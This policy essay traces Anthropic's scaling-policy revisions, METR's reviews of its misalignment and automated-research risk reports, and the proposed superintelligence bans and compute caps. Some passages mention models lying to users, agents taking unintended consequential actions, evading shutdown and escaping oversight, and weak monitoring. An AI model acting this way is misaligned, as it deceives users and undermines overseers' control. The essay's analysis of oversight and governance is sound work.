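Finally, meeting the higher levels looked too expensive for one company, and perhaps impossible. Anthropic cited a report on protecting model weights by the research organisation RAND. RAND judged that its top security standard, meant to withstand the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic chose not to define ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to pass, saying this would defeat the policy's purpose.

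Another argument for the change, which Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold. Doing so would have obliged the company to pay for very costly safeguards or stop work. Since Anthropic also ran and interpreted the tests, it had a reason to find that the threshold was still some way off.

One decision from that month shows why this matters. Under the old policy, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic would have crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, and Anthropic would have had to argue that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that crossing it was getting harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective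 than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. Nothing shows that the burden of crossing the threshold influenced Anthropic's decision, and it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. But outsiders had no good way to check whether the burden had played a part. With ASL-3, by contrast, Anthropic had resolved its doubts in favour of caution, at a level where the burden was manageable.

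### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It has moved security that could withstand state hackers to its recommendations for the industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

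The policy still requires delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Either situation would be hard to establish because companies seldom reveal what they are about to finish. Neither covers a close race with careless rivals, which is when many people would most want someone to stop.

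In place of the broader promise, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic states that the goals are not hard commitments, but it has met some of them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its biological weapons classifiers. It had compared the system with the results of its public bounty programmes. Anthropic both set this goal and judged whether it had met it.

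Other companies had already given themselves room to relax their commitments if their rivals did. In Karnofsky's account, OpenAI's original framework allowed the release only of models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is vaguer. Under it, the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Each clause is understandable by itself, but when several companies hold this option, the least careful of them can give the others grounds to relax their commitments.

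### Was it a broken promise?

Some critics felt that Anthropic had misled them. According to Williams and Freund, the company gave the impression that the pause commitment was binding and did not correct people who believed this. The escape clause is a partial defence, since anyone who read the footnote knew that the promise had conditions, but it is a weak one because Anthropic had gained goodwill from people who thought the commitment was binding. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, described the move away from "implied" commitments to pause as that version's biggest change.

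Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have caused a scandal, while an actual pause would have shown that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding any transparency. They argue that if Anthropic thinks only collective action will work, it should campaign harder for regulation. It could also have offered undemanding commitments of its own, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval before releasing especially capable models.

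But Williams and Freund never thought Anthropic was very likely to pause. If it had left the promise in place and honoured it, it would have fallen behind and, in its own view, lost its ability to do useful safety research. If it had used the escape clause instead, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little to the existing danger, even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund conclude that it was better to drop the promise openly. They also value the Risk Reports because the reports cover some unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally.

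Their case for honesty is persuasive, but it also implies that if informed observers already doubted Anthropic would pause, the promise had less safety value than its wording suggested. In that case, version 3.0 mostly made an existing weakness visible.

Defenders of if-then commitments can reply to people who wanted AI companies to pause in 2023 that a pause then would have achieved little. Anthropic describes the language models of that year as essentially chat interfaces, and it did not activate ASL-3 until 2025. A six-month pause in 2023 would have delayed products that could do little catastrophic harm, and safety researchers would have spent the time studying weak models. If the company instead paused for six months when a model reached the threshold, it would hold back a dangerous model while engineers worked on that model's actual faults. A company that can pause only once should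 therefore wait until then.

This argument is strongest if safety research depends on having advanced models to study. If researchers or governments mainly need more years, an early pause across the whole industry could have helped by delaying the trigger. A pause by Anthropic alone would have done much less. The argument also assumes that the company will still be willing to stop when the trigger comes, although, as Barnett warned, the losses from stopping tend to grow with delay. Nor does it address the critics' complaint about version 3.0, which was the loss of the later pause they had been told to wait for under the if-then approach.

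### METR checks the evidence

Once the policy no longer included the pause, it depended much more on whether outsiders could trust Anthropic's account of its own risks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several parts of that account. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research as "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

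The next review concerned *misalignment*, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument on eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Anthropic had by then raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". According to the investment site Webull, the company thought its arguments would probably still have supported a "very low" rating, but had become less certain after disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

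In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

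The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change. The finding is still awkward for the if-then approach. A model that is safe because it is weak becomes less safe as it improves, and an if-then commitment is supposed to have stronger safeguards ready by then.

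### The threshold arrives

Anthropic revised its policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit, and the current text, version 3.4, adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so even where the policy does not require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees who must receive the complete Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

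Anthropic had the most trouble defining the threshold for automated AI research, which is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. Under version 3.4, a company reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if AI progress runs at double its normal rate, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation and seem likely to produce still faster progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The threshold would not be met if AI merely offset a slowdown from other causes and the overall pace stayed the same.

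In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. The policy attaches different duties to 1.97 and 2, although the estimates are so uncertain that the two are hard to distinguish.

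On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amendment to its investor prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest released model did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Acting on a forecast has an advantage because benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them, and Anthropic admitted that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast when the company has published little of the evidence behind it.

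The declaration is also relevant to the incentive to stay silent, because Anthropic made it under a policy that no longer requires a pause whenever its safeguards fall short. This fits the reasoning behind version 3.0. Anthropic would have to delay only if it had a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model had stronger safeguards. The policy also requires ambitious security research, comprehensive records of AI development that other AI systems search for signs of trouble, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and Risk Reports with outside review. These measures are worthwhile, and Anthropic had already started on several of them.

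On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents the company's recent steps as voluntary. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still describes a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but calls for the industry to slow down and for legislation to make it do so.

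Anthropic paused the general release of new models nine months after it dropped its broader promise to pause. This is some evidence against Williams and Freund's fear that dropping the commitment would make restraint less likely. But Anthropic chose the terms of this pause and can end it when it likes. The pause also leaves new models available for research inside the company after a separate 14-day wait, and such research is the source of danger that the automated-research threshold is meant to address.

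## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and the bills that followed

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because it had made the promise alone. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called for a limit that no company could drop. Its one-sentence statement demands that governments forbid anyone to develop superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control, and until the public firmly supports it.

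Within a year of the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, legislators in Washington and London had turned it into bills. The call required almost nobody to give anything up immediately, but the bills would burden AI companies heavily. This is mainly because superintelligence does not exist, so a ban on it has to begin by restricting work on existing systems.

### What the signatories agreed to

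The signatories came from groups that rarely agree. FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an AI adviser to the Pope, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Soon after the launch, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatures.

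FLI defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. No company had such a system in 2025, so a prohibition would not have forced any company to withdraw a product. Governments banned blinding lasers at a similarly early stage. But the Pentagon saw little use for those weapons, while many AI companies openly aim to build machines that surpass people at everything.

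The signatories disagreed about what the world would lose by waiting. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called superintelligent machines "completely unnecessary", because people could cure diseases with narrower tools. If he is right, the world loses little by prohibiting them, even once companies are able to build them. Bengio wrote in the same announcement that progress towards such systems "could unlock solutions to major global challenges", and wanted scientists to work out how to get there safely. On his view, the prohibition delays something valuable, and the loss depends on how long the two conditions for lifting it take to meet.

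The prohibition could last a very long time, because FLI named nobody to decide when scientists agree or when the public has consented. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and simply required adequate safety measures. He has a point, since the prohibition can end. But it reverses the burden of proof in Anthropic's if-then policy. Anthropic could carry on until tests showed a danger, while under the FLI statement developers would have to stop until scientists agreed that the work was safe. Anthropic's long laboratory trial on biological weapons gave ambiguous results, which under a rule like FLI's would leave the ban in place.

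FLI released a national US poll alongside the statement. According to Hardin, 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and only 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have got this figure by subtracting the 5 percent from 100, which doesn't work because a person can dislike unregulated development and still want American companies to develop superintelligence first under some set of rules.

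None of these three results accounts for the possible drawbacks of a ban. People who want proof of safety first might answer differently if the question mentioned slower medical research or a Chinese lead. The poll is decent evidence that Americans were unhappy with the direction of AI, but much weaker evidence that they would accept what the bills later proposed.

### Where a ban has to begin

A ban that took effect only once a company had built a superintelligence would probably come too late. The campaigners fear that nobody could control such a system or switch it off. The authorities therefore have to stop the work earlier, and to do that they need a definition of the forbidden system, a measurable limit well short of it, and someone with the power to enforce that limit.

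The statement contained none of these. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected that it did not address how to carry out a moratorium or how hard that would be. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Details did follow, as Alexander had suggested, but they also showed why Ball had asked for them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Scher, Abecassis and Peter Barnett, gives the fullest account of what the prohibition in FLI's statement could look like in practice. Companies could keep using existing AI models, but the agreement would prohibit training any new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute GPT-4 needed. Enforcing a ban on something far beyond present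 technology would therefore mean banning the training of any new model as large as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

A cap on training would not be enough, because developers could still reach the forbidden capabilities through better methods. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit research that makes general AI models more capable or that could undermine the inspections. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the prohibited research, few enough for governments to track through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Developers of self-driving cars and other specialised systems could carry on.

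Governments would also have to find the world's AI chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access. The United States and China would lead the coalition and punish violators, starting with diplomacy and sanctions. The halt might last for decades.

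Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their plan the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor computers and researchers, although the plan's supporters think a private company with sole control of a superintelligence would be a worse threat to freedom. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is intolerable. A reader who thinks the risk is far lower, or that safety researchers need better models to study, has much less reason to accept them.

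They recommend introducing the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures while political support is weak. But they don't think governments can wait for a clear danger before stopping. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous capability. And once a company has trained a model that can automate much of AI research, inspectors have to control how people use finished models as well as the training of new ones, which is far more intrusive.

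This part of the plan dates from late 2025, when the four researchers believed the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. If Anthropic was right when it said a year later that it had met its threshold for automated research, governments may already need the more intrusive controls.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill in Congress on 23 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying a system that meets either of two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The second covers AI that can "match or exceed" human thinking in a wide variety of fields, or that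 somebody could easily modify to do so.

The second definition is far easier to meet than FLI's, which requires a system to beat every human at most tasks. Under the bill, a system need only equal human performance, and the summary does not specify whether that means an average person or an expert. A model that writes software, translates and answers legal questions about as well as a competent professional arguably qualifies. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the test as exceeding human ability. This difference could determine whether some products already on sale are legal.

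According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems short of superintelligence if they have "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Read literally, this clause would cover many of today's frontier models, which already have or nearly have some of these abilities. Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 safeguards on Claude because of the first, and Scher and colleagues note that current models sometimes lie to their users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it.

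The pause would be the most immediate burden, because companies would have to stop developing the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would submit plans to the department before starting work and would need its approval before public release. Congress would have to create and fund the department, which would then have to write rules on questions that specialists still dispute, so the pause could easily last more than a year. Casar stressed that the pause would not cover all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

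The department would monitor frontier models from development onwards. It would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution.

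The sponsors also made the ban on superintelligence permanent. FLI had asked for a ban that would end once its two conditions were met, so the bill goes further than the statement even where they are most similar.

The bill has support from some of the people whose work it would stop. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go either extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". A software engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking personally, called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

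The bill had no number when its sponsors announced it, and Congress does not appear to have voted on it since. Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled Congress and members had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

### Sobel's bill and the British refusal

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill two weeks earlier, on 8 September, under a rule that gives backbenchers ten minutes to argue for a new law. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it. Sobel told the Commons that a superintelligence would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

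The definition in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* has nothing to do with intelligence. A system counts as superintelligent if it could seriously damage national security because it is able to overcome or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Sobel had used different words in an earlier proposal. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Both versions avoid the argument over what human-level thinking is. Unfortunately, no one can safely test whether a machine could defeat the army, so the drafters of the bill drew earlier lines around three kinds of *precursor*:

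- *Resources*, beginning with computing power. The largest suppliers would record who their customers are, how much they use and, where known, what for.
- *Skills*. The four on the initial list are breaking into computers, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring large sums of money, and developing dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human direction.
- *Accelerants*, meaning scientific goals that would bring superintelligence closer. The only one on the initial list is automated AI research.

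Anyone who deliberately tried to materially improve one of the four skills would be guilty of facilitating superintelligence and could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally order its model destroyed. A developer accused of doing this deliberately could not argue in defence that the work was beneficial or that it complied with a voluntary safety code, such as Anthropic's policy.

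The bill would also make recklessness a crime, which could affect ordinary model development. If a company's work materially improved a listed skill, the court would presume a substantial risk and then ask whether a reasonable developer would have gone ahead. Developers of general models seldom improve one skill at a time. Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the length of hacking tasks frontier models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the question of reasonableness would arise with nearly every new frontier model.

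The clause on automated research would probably be the first to constrain AI developers. It would be a crime, again with a maximum sentence of life in prison, to let AI systems do a substantial part of AI research unless a person had approved their aims and methods before each important stage. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would immediately have to check whether its researchers were complying.

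ControlAI did include some protections for developers. Individuals would have a defence if they did not intend to do prohibited work, could not reasonably have known they were doing it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Ministers would have to explain why the precautions they required went no further than the threat warranted. But they could also send in inspectors, suspend a company's work, or issue emergency directions lasting up to six months, even to a company that had not broken any rules.

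These provisions would apply only to work done substantially in the United Kingdom. A company that trained its models entirely in Texas would break no British law, and researchers in London could move abroad. The provisions would therefore do little directly for safety unless other countries passed similar laws. The drafters evidently knew this, because the bill would also oblige ministers to seek a worldwide prohibition and to hold an international meeting about it at least every six months.

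On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to build a coalition for a treaty. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, and came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others. In an article arguing for action, Sobel counted over 125 parliamentarians supporting ControlAI's broader call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

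On the day Sobel introduced the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support it but were exploring narrower measures against threats to national security. Later that month, an official answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated that existing regulators would oversee most AI "at the point of use". That approach suits a faulty medical chatbot but does little about a system that becomes dangerous inside a developer's data centre before anyone outside has used it.

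The AI minister then gave another reason at Labour's annual conference, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). He said Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary energy and data centres and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that this overstated the law. Developers may train on material that they own or have licensed, and those who copy without permission mostly risk a lawsuit. The claim also seemed hard to reconcile with the minister's statement of 7 September that he wanted Britain to be a country that "develops, deploys, and benefits from the most advanced AI".

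If the minister were right, Sobel's central prohibition would never restrict anyone, and the government could accept it without giving anything up. The refusal makes more sense as a response to the rest of the bill, because the clauses on skills and automated research would restrict companies that the government hopes to attract.

The bill's second reading was due on 13 November. Private members' bills very rarely become law without government support, and this one seems to have gone no further. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) noted that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI and that the government lacked powers to stop the deployment of a dangerous model. The committee, made up of MPs from three parties, recommended targeted laws and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

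### Too early, too vague, or a gift to China

Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the British government told the House of Lords in January 2026 that people still disagreed about what superintelligence is and whether anyone can build it. Critics conclude that a ban is premature. This would be a weak objection to FLI's statement, because nothing is lost by banning something that can't be built. It is a better objection to the bills, which draw the line earlier and would restrict work now to prevent a danger that might be decades away.

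Andrea Miotti of ControlAI answered the charge of prematurity in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), arguing that governments should act instead of "waiting for another warning shot". Narayan described several incidents from that summer, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute, in which AI agents took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. These incidents are a good argument for tighter control of agents, but they are little evidence of how close superintelligence is. Scher and colleagues have a better reply, that nobody can predict when dangerous capabilities will arrive and that stopping afterwards is much harder. Their argument does not settle how many years of useful work a country should give up as insurance.

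Definitions of superintelligence also still differ. FLI compares a machine with all humans, Sanders and Casar compare it with humans in general, and Sobel compares it with the British state. President Trump has added to the confusion with a plan, reported by Roll Call, to call all AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" made it sound fake.

Supporters can reply that legislators do not need to define superintelligence if they can list the abilities that worry them, and ministers could extend Sobel's list as the technology changes. Criminal courts also apply loose words like "reckless" every day, but they have long experience of reckless driving and none of reckless model training. A researcher who faces life in prison can fairly ask for a more exact standard than a "meaningful increase" in a skill. Tightening the definitions, however, would run into the dilemma Crootof described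 for autonomous weapons.

The most influential objection in Washington is that a country that stops alone would lose its lead to rivals. Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry and elsewhere opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Even the strongest advocates of a halt concede much of this. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

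Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that Trump could do the same with Xi Jinping. But Reagan and Gorbachev were limiting weapons that both sides could count. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements abroad, but American companies would have to stop first. Sanders and Casar could have met the objection by delaying the pause until China accepted one too. That would have made the bill easier to support, but it would also have let the Chinese government decide when American safety rules began.

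FLI's own demands have become more specific. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) calls on every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, to make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". In the same week, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 governments in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

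British MPs also kept up the pressure. In October, Mansfield's *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (2026) reported that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, would use a debate to seek limits on superintelligence and an international agreement. On 30 November, Burnham warned that AI able to improve itself without human direction would be a "dangerous tipping point", and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety through the G20 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He proposed that humans keep control, that developers report incidents, that independent experts check their work, and that the public have reason to trust the technology, but he did not propose any prohibition.

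## Caps on training compute set above current models

Legislators can cap the number of operations used to train a model without defining superintelligence. Those in Washington and London have yet to find a workable definition. A developer can calculate before training starts whether a planned run would exceed the cap. If the cap is high enough, nobody has to cancel anything when the law passes.

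The case for limiting compute rests on how AI has improved so far. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) reports that the compute behind the top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion over fourteen years. That is about 4.5-fold a year, and many of the best-known advances came with the larger runs. If bigger runs produce more dangerous models, a limit on their size should prevent the most dangerous models from being built.

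### The proposed caps

Andrea Miotti and colleagues proposed a cap of 10^27 FLOP, as did Anthony Aguirre of FLI. Koopmanschap and Barten compare both plans with six others in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) and note that such agreements depend largely on controlling the hardware. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a "Compute Pause Button", a system of chip controls that could halt training beyond a critical threshold. They mention that regulatory proposals often use 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling, and that crossing it brings closer scrutiny. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the lowest cap, 10^24 FLOP.

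All these plans date from 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February of that year. Some people have suggested that xAI later completed a training run of 10^27 FLOP, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calls this dubious and cites other estimates closer to 10^26.

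| Proposal | Cap (FLOP) | Compared with the largest known runs in 2025 | Compared with the largest runs in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 | Above, by up to ten times | Probably still above, but perhaps not for long |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25, as an initial ceiling | Below | Below |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Far below | Far below |

Only the 10^27 FLOPs cap was ever above the training compute of the leading models, and nobody outside the companies can say exactly how far above it the cap remains. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, estimated that the leading models used roughly 10^27 FLOPs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later Anthropic gave a much lower figure for most of its own models.

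A cap of 10^27 operations would have barely constrained developers in 2025, because they had their own reasons to stay below it. According to the publication Transformer, a run of that size would have tied up a company's chips for months, and most companies would have had to spread it across several data centres, which is less efficient. Researchers were also finding cheaper ways to improve their models. Developers would all have complied with the cap, but as Downs and colleagues argued about treaties, full compliance can mean that a rule requires little change.

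### Why Scher and colleagues set theirs low

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their capabilities, but they use compute because it is known before training. They weigh the harm of a cap set too low, which would deprive the world of some useful models until governments raised it, against the harm of one set too high, which might let a company lawfully train a dangerous model that nobody could verifiably delete.

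They based the cap on the models of August 2025, when one near the state of the art, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, had taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They expected models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP to be safe with the methods of that time, but wanted a margin because methods would improve before any treaty took effect.

Between 50 and 100 existing models had used more than 10^24 FLOP in training. The treaty would allow their continued use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Any new run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone could keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities, but a training run on those chips would take about two years to reach the 10^24 cap.

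Governments have accepted limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The AI treaty would require less in one way, since no company would have to destroy a model. But it would also require companies to stop making better models, and investors have paid for chips expecting those models to be built.

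If the danger is extinction, setting the cap too high seems worse than setting it too low. That is a reason to set it below one's best guess of where the danger begins, but it doesn't justify the specific figure of 10^24, which Scher and colleagues describe as a guess that needs more study. Someone who thinks dangerous models are still far off could accept the same reasoning and choose a cap a hundred times higher.

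### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. The total for each model includes *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid algorithmic progress and considers training compute an insufficient guide to what a model can do.

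A company improved on the best models in the world with less than a tenth of the compute that a cap of 10^27 would allow. It could have complied for the whole year without changing any of its new models. Even a cap of 10^26, which in early 2025 seemed to restrict only the largest models, would have permitted most of them.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Epoch AI had labelled its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, as speculative, and thought the true number could be anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. In March 2025 Anthropic itself had led people to expect growth, when the blogger Simon Willison (2025) relayed its statement that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger. Legislators who want a cap "just above current models" cannot choose one sensibly without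 knowing how much compute those models took, so they would need companies to report it.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, but Nesov guesses that the largest ones used more, perhaps 3 × 10^26, and that a run Anthropic has postponed until January 2027 will need about 1.5 × 10^27.

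If he is right about that run, a cap of 10^27 could bind within weeks, and Anthropic would have to shrink the run by a third. But if methods improve sixfold a year, efficiency gains would offset that cut in less than three months.

### How a fixed cap loosens

If a capability needs C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, it will need C/r^t operations after t years. If a capability needs 10^27 FLOP today, a cap at 10^27 only just keeps it out of reach. With r at 6, that capability will need about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP after one year, 2.8 × 10^25 after two and 4.6 × 10^24 after three, which is less than half a percent of the cap.

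Nobody knows r well. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, so sixfold is towards the cautious end.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after one year | Years until 10^25 is enough | Years until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^26 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^26 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

At the slow end, a government has several years to notice that its cap has become too loose, but at the fast end, a cap could become obsolete before parliaments ratified it.

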